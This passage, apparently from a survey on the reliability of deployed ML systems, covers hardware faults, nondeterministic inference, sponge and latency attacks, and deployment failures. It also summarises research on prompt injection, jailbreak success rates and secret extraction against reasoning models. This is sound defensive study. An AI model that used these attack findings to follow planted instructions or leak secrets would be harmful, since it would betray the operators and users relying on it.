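Xia and colleagues injected errors into different parts of two small models. Errors in the queries and keys, which determine how strongly earlier words influence the current one, barely changed the loss at first but led to the largest differences at the end of training. Errors in most other parts of the forward pass caused large jumps in the loss that faded. Monitoring only the loss would therefore miss the more harmful errors, so the researchers compute the queries and keys twice and compare the results.

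For the backward pass, they use the rule about exponent bits. Gradients are usually tiny, so more of their exponent bits are 0, and flipping a 0 makes a number larger. A gradient of $2^{-20}$ has the stored exponent 01101011. Flipping bit 4, the fourth from the left, multiplies the gradient by 65,536. If the trainer first multiplies all gradients by $2^{15}$, the stored exponent becomes 01111010, and the same flip divides the gradient by 65,536 instead. The trainer undoes the scaling before updating the weights. Together with a third check, these measures slowed training by 1.7% for one model and 6.8% for another. In the same tests, Altenbernd and colleagues' method had an overhead of 11% to 12%, compared with the 1% that group had measured, so overheads depend heavily on the model and the implementation.

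### Why healthy machines give different answers

Identical weights can give different answers even when no hardware is faulty, because computers round after every addition and the result can therefore depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bf16. The next number above 1 that bf16 can represent is 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and 1.0043 then rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1 again.

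A GPU splits long sums into pieces and adds up the pieces in parallel. The split depends on the type of GPU, how many GPUs share the work, and the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a user who sends the same prompt twice can get different answers because other users' requests changed the batch. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company quoted in Willison (2025), considers this the main reason online models are inconsistent.

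The differences matter most when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another, so in the second run it chose "have" and everything after that word could change. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found that probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied the most, by similar amounts in all the models and GPUs they tested, including Huawei's. A model that is usually confident or writes short answers is therefore less likely to change its output.

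Yuan and colleagues ran four models in 12 configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two and four) and three batch sizes. The models always chose the most likely token, which many people assume makes the output repeatable. The table shows how much results varied between configurations for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering. AIME'24 and MATH500 are sets of mathematics problems.

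| Format | Standard deviation of accuracy, AIME'24 | Standard deviation of accuracy, MATH500 | Average standard deviation of length, AIME'24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 9.15 points | 1.04 points | 9,190 tokens |
| float16 | 5.74 points | 1.12 points | 5,990 tokens |
| float32 | 0 | 0.12 points | 0 |

AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three of them. On the 500 problems of MATH500, most of the changes cancelled out, although over 90% of the answers in bf16 differed somewhere between configurations, compared with 2.2% in float32. Two models that ordinarily answer without long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on AIME'24. Rounding differences mostly change which problems a model gets right and give no reason to expect lower accuracy on average, but a gap of several points on a small benchmark may come from the server's configuration.

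### Protection against faults

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that are used to check whether stored data has changed. A common version adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data and can repair one flipped bit and detect two. It can miss three or more, and it does not protect against errors in calculations.

Checksums can catch some hardware faults. Suppose a computer multiplies the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the column (5, 6). The results, 17 and 39, add up to 56. The computer can also add the rows first, which gives (4, 6), and multiply that by the column, which gives 56 again. If a fault turned 39 into 103, the two totals would differ. For large matrices, this check takes much less computation than repeating the multiplication.

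Engineers can reduce the overhead further by checking only where errors matter. Huang and colleagues estimate that protecting about 31% of the multiplication work would prevent 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss from injected faults. In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) designed a checking circuit that ignores errors a language model can tolerate. The circuit adds 1.42% to the chip's area and 1.79% to its power use.

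Ma and colleagues tried checksums on their faulty machines but could not reliably detect the corruption. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that those faults lay outside the matrix multiplication circuits. Checksums do well in injection studies partly because the researchers put the errors where checksums can detect them.

Repeating a calculation covers more kinds of error and need not double the amount of computation. Huang and colleagues compute only the first token twice and start again if the two versions differ. This caught 82% of the harmful calculation errors they injected up to that point and delayed the first token by 3.4%. Repetition can't detect a permanent fault that gives the same wrong answer both times.

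### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Float32 makes rounding differences much smaller but takes about twice the memory and time of bf16. LayerCast, a compromise from Yuan and colleagues, stores weights in bf16 and calculates in float32. It uses 34% less memory than full float32, and with it fewer than 3.4% of answers differed between configurations.

Another approach is to fix the order of the additions. GPUs run each operation using a small program called a kernel. A kernel is batch-invariant if it gives a request exactly the same output regardless of the other requests in its batch. Servers usually pick the fastest kernel for each batch size, so giving up that choice slows them down. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request that needed repeatable output reduced the throughput of its whole batch by 56%.

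Newer methods add much less running time. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed shape so that the server can keep using fast kernels whose results depend only on that shape. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape, which increased running time by 5% to 7% in tests with batches of four, while batch-invariant kernels more than doubled it. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes the few values that make the choice of kernel depend on the batch. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the servers' built-in repeatable modes.

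New kernels can bring the problem back. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, checked 83 published kernels written by AI agents and found that 19 were not batch-invariant. The agents' developers had tested the kernels for speed and approximate correctness, and a kernel with small rounding differences passes both tests. When Bao and colleagues added checks for batch invariance to three such agents, the share of kernels that passed rose from 68% to 92%, and the kernels kept 92% of their speed gain.

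Batch invariance holds only for one combination of hardware and software, so two types of GPU may still produce different results. Among GPUs of the same type, it also makes faults easier to find, because if healthy machines always produce bit-identical results, any difference between machines indicates a fault. Ma and colleagues relied on this when they compared faulty and healthy machines.

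## Limits on the computation allowed for each answer

A model can fail even on hardware that works correctly if it has too little time or energy to finish its answer. Operators can give a model extra inference-time compute, the computation it uses to produce one answer, to help it resist attacks, but attackers can try to use up that computation.

### Answers that arrive too late

By the time a detector has finished processing a video frame, the cars and pedestrians have moved. An ordinary test ignores this, because it compares each answer with the frame that the answer describes. Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, proposed streaming accuracy, which compares the newest available answer with the state of the world at that moment. If $y_i$ is the true state at time $t_i$, and $\hat{y}_{\varphi(t_i)}$ is the last answer the detector finished before $t_i$, the streaming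 loss is

$$L_{\text{streaming}}=L\big(\{(y_i,\hat{y}_{\varphi(t_i)})\}_{i=1}^{T}\big),$$

where $L$ can be any loss for single frames. An old answer counts until a new one replaces it.

Suppose a car 4.5 metres long crosses the view at 10 metres per second, and the camera records 30 frames per second. A slow detector draws a perfect box around the car but takes 700 milliseconds. Its newest box is between 0.7 and 1.4 seconds old, so it trails the car by 7 to 14 metres and never overlaps it. A faster detector takes 57 milliseconds. Its newest box is at most about 147 milliseconds old, even if it started on a slightly out-of-date frame, so it trails the car by 0.6 to 1.5 metres. The overlap between this box and the true one is then at least half of the total area they cover, which is a common threshold for a correct detection. The faster detector therefore performs better here even if it misses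 the car in one frame out of five.

Li, Wang and Ramanan measured the effect on 24 videos of city driving, using one GPU. They scored the results by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with missed objects, false alarms and badly placed boxes.

| Set-up | Time per frame | Streaming score |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate detector, full resolution | 701 ms | 6.2 |
| Fast detector, one-fifth resolution | 31 ms | 6.0 |
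| Intermediate detector, half resolution | 57 ms | 12.0 |
| Same, with better scheduling | 57 ms | 13.0 |
| Same, with scheduling and forecasting | 57 ms | 16.7 |
| Intermediate detector, three-quarters resolution, with both | 93 ms | 17.8 |

The accurate detector scored 38.0 in the ordinary test. The fast detector keeps up with the video, as engineers often require, but it works on such small images that it finds almost only large objects. With better scheduling, the detector sometimes waits a few milliseconds for a fresh frame instead of starting on one that will soon be out of date. Forecasting extrapolates each object's motion to the present, which makes a slower, more accurate detector worthwhile.

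A streaming score measures a detector together with its hardware and the software around it. Compression can raise the score by saving time, even when it lowers accuracy on single frames. Randomized smoothing would lower the score because it runs the model many times per frame. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) extends the test to three-dimensional detection and lets testers set delays to match a particular hardware platform.

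Streaming accuracy doesn't account for energy use. MLPerf Tiny, a benchmark suite for microcontrollers and similar devices, covers accuracy, latency and energy. But it uses standard test data, so its results don't show how a device performs in fog or under adversarial attack.

### More reasoning as a defence

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and an operator can let them write more. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resist attack. In many of their tests, the model had to do a task such as arithmetic while ignoring a passage that an attacker controlled. The researchers varied both the attacker's resources and the amount of reasoning, and found that more reasoning usually brought the attack's success rate down towards zero when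 the attacker's resources were fixed. They hadn't trained the models against these attacks. More reasoning also generally improves accuracy on clean inputs, whereas adversarial training tends to lower it.

Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between each took about 16 attempts, and the small differences among them mean little because each level had only 20 successful prompts.

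Zaremba and colleagues also report exceptions:

- More reasoning did not help against misuse requests when it was unclear what the rules prohibited. The attacker could usually find a wording for which a helpful answer arguably broke no rule.
- Some attacks worked better with a little reasoning than with almost none, probably because the model needed some reasoning to do what the attacker wanted.
- At all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of runs than in typical ones. The model may have been stuck in unproductive loops, but effective attacks may also cause longer reasoning, so the length itself need not have done the harm.

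Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar gains in open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens, cutting the model off at the limit and prompting it to continue if it stopped early. With the largest budget, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of the instructions planted in its input data, up from 35%. It protected a secret in its instructions about 80% of the time, up from 60%. Refusals of openly harmful requests hardly changed.

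The result reversed when they scored the intermediate reasoning instead of the final answer. In the test with planted instructions, R1-Qwen-14B's robustness fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. Part of this is arithmetic, because a longer text has more places for something harmful to appear. If each token has at least a probability $p$ of being harmful, whatever came before it, the chance of at least one harmful token among $L$ is at least

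$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

With $p$ at 1 in 10,000, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. If visible reasoning reveals a password, the attack has succeeded even if the final answer leaves the password out. But if the model repeats a planted instruction and then rejects it, the attacker has usually gained nothing, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Hiding the reasoning protects secrets better but doesn't help if the model can operate software while it reasons. In a simulation of this situation, Phi-4-reasoning's robustness fell from 100% at 100 tokens to about 87% at 8,000.

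### When extra compute helps

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, argue that extra compute helps mainly when training has prepared a model for the kind of input it faces. They cite Zaremba and colleagues' results on altered images, where attack success fell only from 46% to 39%. They also ran PGD against three models that take images and text, and counted the steps it needed to succeed. They added compute by including a correct description of the image in the prompt up to five times, with an instruction to trust the description over the image.

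| Adversarial training | Budget of 16 levels, no description | Budget of 16 levels, five copies | Budget of 64 levels, no description | Budget of 64 levels, five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 18.8 | 27.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Extensive | Over 100 | Over 100 | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The pattern fits their hypothesis, but a correct description adds information as well as computation. For the most robust model, the first copy of the description raised the number of steps from 25.4 to 50.8. The other four together added 12.4, and each average had a standard error of about 9. Better evidence comes from a reasoning model with 20 billion parameters, which gained significantly from thousands of tokens of reasoning only after the researchers made its image encoder more robust.

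Work from 2026 reports more cases where reasoning helps little or does harm. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, switched reasoning on and off in four open models and compared their responses to harmful and harmless requests. The outcome was the same either way for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of request. With reasoning on, three models tended to comply more with both types of request and the fourth tended to refuse more of both, so none got better both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. Making the models reason beyond their natural stopping point didn't help either. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) reports that switching on reasoning raised attack success against one model, Qwen-Flash, in seven of eight comparisons.

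Reasoning seems to help most when the model has a clear rule and enough information to check the input against it. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) tested such a case with fast decision models, which choose an action on a web page without writing any reasoning. Four of these models averaged 91.0% accuracy on clean pages, but in 81.2% of tasks, at least one of two false claims placed on the page led the model to the action the attacker wanted.

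The researchers then compared OpenAI's Luna Decisions with GPT-6 Luna, a chat model built on the same base, on 48 tasks with a prompt that urged caution. Luna Decisions took 0.29 seconds on average and was right on 38.5% of the altered pages. GPT-6 Luna wrote about 28 tokens of reasoning, took 1.94 seconds and was right on 95.8%.

Li, Wu and colleagues attribute this difference to the short reasoning, but their figures suggest that the reasoning explains only part of it. Attack success was 51.0% for Luna Decisions, 19.8% for GPT-6 Luna without reasoning and 4.2% for GPT-6 Luna with reasoning. Switching to the chat model, even without reasoning, therefore accounted for two-thirds of the drop.

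Accepting the fast model's answer when it is confident and sending the rest to a slower model would save time, but attacks can leave confidence high even when the answer is wrong. Jev 1.13, one of the four decision models, had an average confidence of 93% on clean pages and was right on 95% of them. On pages with a false conclusion, its average confidence was still 83%, but it was right on only 37%.

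### Inputs that waste computation

Sponge examples are inputs chosen to make a model use as much time or energy as possible. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*, showed that inputs of the same size can require very different amounts of time and energy. In a language model, unfamiliar strings split into more tokens, which take more computation to process. For example, one wrong letter in "Athazagoraphobia" raises the count from four to seven. The model also writes its output one token at a time, so a longer output takes more time and energy. Most image classifiers perform the same operations on every picture, but some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so pictures that produce fewer zeros use more energy on those chips.

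On three translation models, sponge examples took 23 to 26 times as long as ordinary sentences of the same length and used 26 to 31 times as much energy. On image classifiers, they raised energy use by only 1% to 3%. With inputs of 50 characters, the response time of Microsoft's online translator rose from about 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds. Processing random text took up to 13.5 times as much energy as processing natural text on one task, so garbled input can slow a system down even when nobody is attacking it.

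Reasoning models are more exposed because the length of their reasoning depends on the input. *OverThink* (2025) reports that inputs altered in ways meant to preserve the expected answers increased reasoning by up to 46, 27 and 12 times on three sets of questions.

Ordinary robust accuracy misses such attacks because it counts a correct answer as a success however long it takes. A test can include time by requiring the answer to be both correct and punctual. If $C(x)$ is the time the model takes on input $x$ and $T$ is the deadline, on-time robust accuracy is

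$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\min_{\delta\in S}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{and}\ C(x+\delta)\le T\}\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 requests correctly under an attack that aims for wrong answers, but a second attack, aimed at delay, makes 400 of those 950 late. The ordinary figure is 95%, while on-time robust accuracy is at most 55%.

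A slower model does not always make the whole system fail. In their survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain that the outcome depends on how much of the total response time the attacked step takes, how much spare time the system has, and what it does when an answer is late. If a system has 150 milliseconds to respond and normally takes 100, a fivefold slowdown in a 10-millisecond step raises the total to 140, which is still within the limit, while the same slowdown in a 50-millisecond step raises it to 300, which exceeds it.

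The simplest defence is to limit computation. Shumailov and colleagues suggest measuring how much ordinary inputs use and stopping any run that goes well beyond that. This protects a battery, but a car that receives an error message still can't identify what is in front of it, so it also needs a safe fallback. Gu and colleagues add that the limit has to restrict what enters a computationally heavy step, because discarding surplus results afterwards doesn't save the computation that produced them. Limiting a reasoning model's tokens can also weaken its defence against planted instructions. QwQ-32B resisted only 35% of them with 100 tokens.

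### Robustness as a curve over compute

Robust accuracy measured at one reasoning setting and against one attacker gives little information about other combinations. Reporting $R(c,a)$, the share of inputs that a model still answers correctly when it uses compute $c$ on each answer and the attacker uses resources $a$, is more informative. Zaremba and colleagues chart their results this way, with the model's reasoning on one axis and the attacker's resources on the other.

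Testers need to try several values of $c$ because the curve can change direction. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) studied a model trained on tampered examples. One attack's success fell by 12% between 512 and 2,048 reasoning tokens, but the faulty reasoning returned at 4,096 and above. A test that stopped at 2,048 would have suggested steady improvement. At each value of $c$, testers should also report clean accuracy and, for chat models, refusals of harmless requests, since a model can resist all misuse simply by refusing every request.

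The compute axis should show how much compute the model used, since a setting such as "high" can mean a different amount for every question. Token counts are easy to record but hard to compare across models, while seconds and joules depend on the hardware. An average can hide the slow answers that sponge examples produce, so testers should also report the slowest 1%.

A report should state how many attempts or optimization steps the attacker used, how much of the input the attacker controlled, and whether the attacker could see the model's reasoning. It should also state whether the attacker developed the attack at the same compute level that the tester scored. When Zaremba and colleagues reused successful prompts at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Tests using prompts written for one level may therefore understate the risk at another.

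An operator who knows both amounts can judge whether the extra compute is worth its price. The operator pays for longer reasoning on every request, including those from honest users, while the attacker pays only for attacks. Doubling the number of attempts an attacker needs matters most when the operator limits attempts, for example by closing an account after ten failures. If attempts were independent, the averages for o1-preview would imply that an attacker has a 61% chance of succeeding within ten attempts at the lowest reasoning level and a 36% chance at the highest.

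## Reports from systems in use

Reports from systems in use describe failures that researchers didn't arrange and that earlier testing often missed. A single case can prove that a type of failure happens outside the laboratory. It can also identify the cause, most convincingly when the failure stops after engineers undo one change. It can't show how common the failure is, because nobody knows how many similar systems worked well or failed unnoticed.

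### Eye photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina, and the damage can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses there photographed patients' eyes, sent the photographs away and waited up to 10 weeks for a result. Google Health's classifier could return a result in under 10 minutes with over 90% accuracy. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched nurses use it in 11 clinics and interviewed them.

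The developers had trained the classifier on high-quality scans and set it to reject pictures below a quality threshold. Nurses often worked in poor light and photographed dozens of patients an hour, and the classifier rejected more than a fifth of their pictures. Rejecting a dark picture is safer than guessing, but patients whose pictures were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses found this frustrating when they saw no sign of disease in the picture.

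Accuracy measured only on accepted pictures does not show how many pictures the classifier rejects. If it rejects 210 of 1,000 pictures and classifies 90% of the rest correctly, only 711 pictures get a correct result immediately.

Slow internet connections also limited screening at the clinics, because the system uploaded every picture to a remote server. One nurse with a slow connection reported screening only 10 patients in two hours.

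Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reports that eye specialists began reviewing the ungradable pictures alongside the patients' medical records, so that a rejected picture no longer led automatically to a referral. This remedy changed the study's procedure and left the classifier as it was.

Poor images remained a problem in later studies. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a trial at nine Thai primary care sites, found an accuracy of 94.7%, but Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) gives a rejection rate of 8% to 39% for community screening in Thailand. In a comparison reported by MDedge, 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, against 14.5% from specialist settings. Lighting isn't the only cause, since some of the primary care photographs showed an eyelid or the curtains.

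### Hospital cues in chest X-rays

Researchers can also find such a failure before anyone uses the model. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers on a simulated screening task with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They were auditing experimental models, although people often cite the paper as an example of a failure in use.

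About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so a classifier could do well by recognizing the hospital. Networks could distinguish Mount Sinai's X-rays from the NIH's more than 99.9% of the time. Sorting the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. AUC is the chance that an X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than one without, and guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

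Zech and colleagues then tested the explanation by changing the mix of training images. When pneumonia was equally common in the images from both hospitals, performance did not drop in Indiana. When they made it ten times as common at one hospital, the score rose at the two hospitals that supplied the training images but not in Indiana. Reports from the field rarely include a controlled comparison like this, so their evidence that a model relies on a spurious feature is usually weaker.

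Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes another, more recent experiment. The chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the laboratory, but when volunteers wrote the prompts themselves, the results were worse than with a Google search. This is a natural shift because the prompts changed while the models stayed the same. However, volunteers with an assigned problem may behave differently from people who are ill.

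### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

In August 2025 users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the decline to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and aims for the same quality on each.

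| Fault | Began | Fixed or undone | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | From September 4 | Sonnet 4 |
| Corrupted output | August 25 | By September 2 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
| Faulty selection of likely tokens | August 25–26 | September 4–12 | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

The routing error sent some short requests to servers configured for an upcoming version with a million-token context window. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 a routine load-balancing change sent more short requests to those servers, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16%. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got many poor answers in a row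 while others noticed nothing.

The corrupted output came from a misconfiguration of the TPU servers. A speed optimization occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and obvious syntax errors in code.

The third fault dates back to at least December 2024, when engineers noticed that the TPU version of Claude sometimes dropped the most probable token. Claude picks each token at random from the most probable candidates. The model calculated probabilities in bf16, but the compiler, which translates the program for the chip, carried out some steps in float32 to save time. As a result, different steps sometimes identified different tokens as the most probable, and the top token was lost. Engineers added a workaround.

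In late August 2025 Anthropic fixed the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a second bug. To save time, the servers used approximate top-k, a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. Its errors should have affected only unlikely tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results. Suppose the top three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%. If the first is dropped, the model picks the second 62.5% of the time and the third 37.5% of the time. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic switched to exact top-k and moved some operations to float32, which was slightly less efficient.

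Users received a different build from the intended one, and two of the three faults involved code meant to save time. None of the faults involved quantization, and the hardware worked correctly, unlike in cases of silent data corruption.

Anthropic tests changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups, but these missed the faults. One reason was noise. A misrouting error affecting 0.8% of requests would have lowered average accuracy by at most 0.8 of a percentage point, which is less than the margin of error of about 2.5 points on a 1,000-question benchmark where a model scores 80%. Claude also often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result can miss the fault.

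Complaints were hard to interpret because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, the engineers didn't immediately connect the increase to that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use.

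The postmortem is strong evidence of how the bugs caused failures, especially for the approximate top-k bug, which engineers reproduced in a short program. It is weaker evidence of the extent of the damage, because its percentages are for affected requests rather than bad answers, and outsiders can't check them. Anthropic also never reproduced the top-k bug on Sonnet 4 and undid the change there only as a precaution.

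### The same open model on different hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies can run the model, each with its own build. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, heard from users whose benchmark scores looked wrong. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* (2026) attributes many of these cases to wrong sampling settings, and the company began to enforce the correct ones on its own service. It then found a large gap between its service and another host's on one benchmark, and found in further tests that such gaps were widespread.

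vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces one such gap in detail. vLLM is a widely used open-source program for running language models. The test sends 4,000 requests and counts how often the model correctly calls a software tool. Moonshot's own service made 1,286 valid calls. The same model on vLLM made 218, for three reasons:

- vLLM left out a setting that adds the marker for the start of the model's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text.
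- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the code for that list ended up in the prompt.
- vLLM discarded usable calls if their identifiers deviated slightly from the expected format.

After repairs, mainly to the first two, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the user hadn't offered, which Moonshot's service blocks with a separate filter. Quantization had not caused the original gap.

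The Kimi Vendor Verifier, which Moonshot released with its K2.6 model, has six tests for finding such faults.

| Test | What the model or host has to do | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Enforce the required settings | Wrong sampling parameters |
| OCRBench | Read text in images (about five minutes) | A broken image pipeline |
| MMMU Pro | Answer questions about varied images | Faulty preparation of images |
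| AIME2025 | Solve mathematics problems at length | Errors in stored intermediate results, and quantization damage that short tests miss |
| K2VV ToolCall | Call tools at the right time and in the right format | Small tool errors that add up in agents |
| SWE-Bench | Complete programming tasks as an agent | Faults in the full agent set-up |

AIME2025 has only 30 problems, but the verifier averages 32 attempts at each. At the official score of 98.4%, the standard error is at most about 0.4 percentage points, small enough to detect modest damage. The suite takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot doesn't publish the SWE-Bench part because it depends on a separate test environment.

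The verifier compares hosts with Moonshot's service, so it can't detect a fault that a host and the service share. A host could also pass with one build and give customers a different one. Moonshot plans a public leaderboard with continuous testing, which would make that substitution harder if the test requests looked like ordinary ones.

### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence that criminals use the attacks researchers study. They searched the AI Incident Database, which held over 1,600 reports at the time, and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords.

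In July 2022 the detector, which was built to catch criminals, was uncertain about 9,174 of several hundred thousand inputs and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these, stopping once they had found 100 that might be deliberate evasion. The other 98% differed from the detector's training data because of natural shift, such as a company's new logo.

The attackers behind the 100 evasive pages used simple methods, often several at once. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. On others, they left out the name or logo. Phishers have used some of these methods for decades, and none requires knowledge of a model's gradients.

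Apruzzese and colleagues concede that attackers may have used gradients, since only the attacker knows how a page was made. Their sample also excludes any attack that made the detector confidently wrong, because it would never have reached the analysts. The method is therefore most likely to miss the most effective attacks.

The same paper explains why the attacks usually studied in research are hard to carry out on a large service. Facebook's spam defence has four layers, which look in turn for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, abnormal behaviour and forbidden content. The first layer blocks the rapid, repeated queries that many attacks need. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and the response may come late or differ between identical attempts.

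The number of queries can be a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest, teams altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors, and four teams got every page past all seven. The winners, two security researchers, used 320 queries but didn't finish until the last of the 42 days. The third-place entrant, working alone, used 608 queries and finished in 12 days.

Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) examined 450,000 real phishing sites. Attackers evaded detectors mainly by attacking the software around the model, imitating harmless logos or removing logos. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found that attacks on commercial image services work less well than research papers suggest. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on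 ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade detection, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

These findings support Gilmer and colleagues' doubts about norm budgets, at least for detectors of spam, phishing and intrusion. They are less informative about chat models, where rewording a request is an easy attack.

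### Managing attacks outside the model

If attackers rarely use the methods that adversarial training guards against, a company may do better to protect the system around the model. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), make this case with a simple cost model. Let $p$ be the share of inputs that are attacks, $A$ the ordinary model's accuracy and $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model is as accurate under attack as on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

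$$z=pA.$$

If a standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust model is worth using only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Training costs further weaken the case for it.

Equal costs are a poor assumption for a bank, where an ordinary customer may repay a mistaken loan and a fraudster won't. If an ordinary error costs $c_n$, a successful attack costs $c_a$, and the robust model withstands only a share $r$ of attacks, the break-even point becomes

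$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{c_n}{c_a}\cdot\frac{z}{r}.$$

For the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, $z$ is about 1.1 points and $r$ is about 74%. If a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary error, the network is worth using when more than about 1.5% of inputs are attacks. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 1 input in 6,700. Whether to use the network therefore depends heavily on the attack rate and the relative harm of attacks, which few companies know.

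Raff and colleagues suggest several ways to make attacks rarer or less useful:

- require a payment card or a security key before anyone can query the model;
- add rules written by people, which an attacker must also satisfy;
- retrain regularly, so that an attack developed against the old model may stop working;
- have people carefully check a random sample of predictions.

Random checks also help to estimate $p$, the share of inputs that are attacks. If none of $n$ sampled inputs is an attack, $p$ is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Three hundred clean checks would put $p$ below 1%, but ruling out a rate of 1 in 6,700 would take about 20,000. These figures assume that the checkers recognize every attack they see.

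Raff and colleagues describe a fraud against a Chinese government tax office in which criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a face recognition check and obtained $77 million. They argue that in-person registration and a cryptographic key would have been safer than a more robust face recognizer. In another case, people could take apart the antivirus program Cylance, find the text strings it treated as signs of a harmless file and add them to malicious files. Here they consider robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies, because every customer has a copy of the detector.

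That exception is important for compressed models, which often run on customers' own devices. Raff and colleagues also make exceptions for governments, banks, and companies that supply models for other firms' products. They expect attacks on models to become more attractive as companies block easier kinds of attack. They base their ratings of which attacks are realistic largely on their own judgement and the scarcity of known cases.

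### How people found the failures

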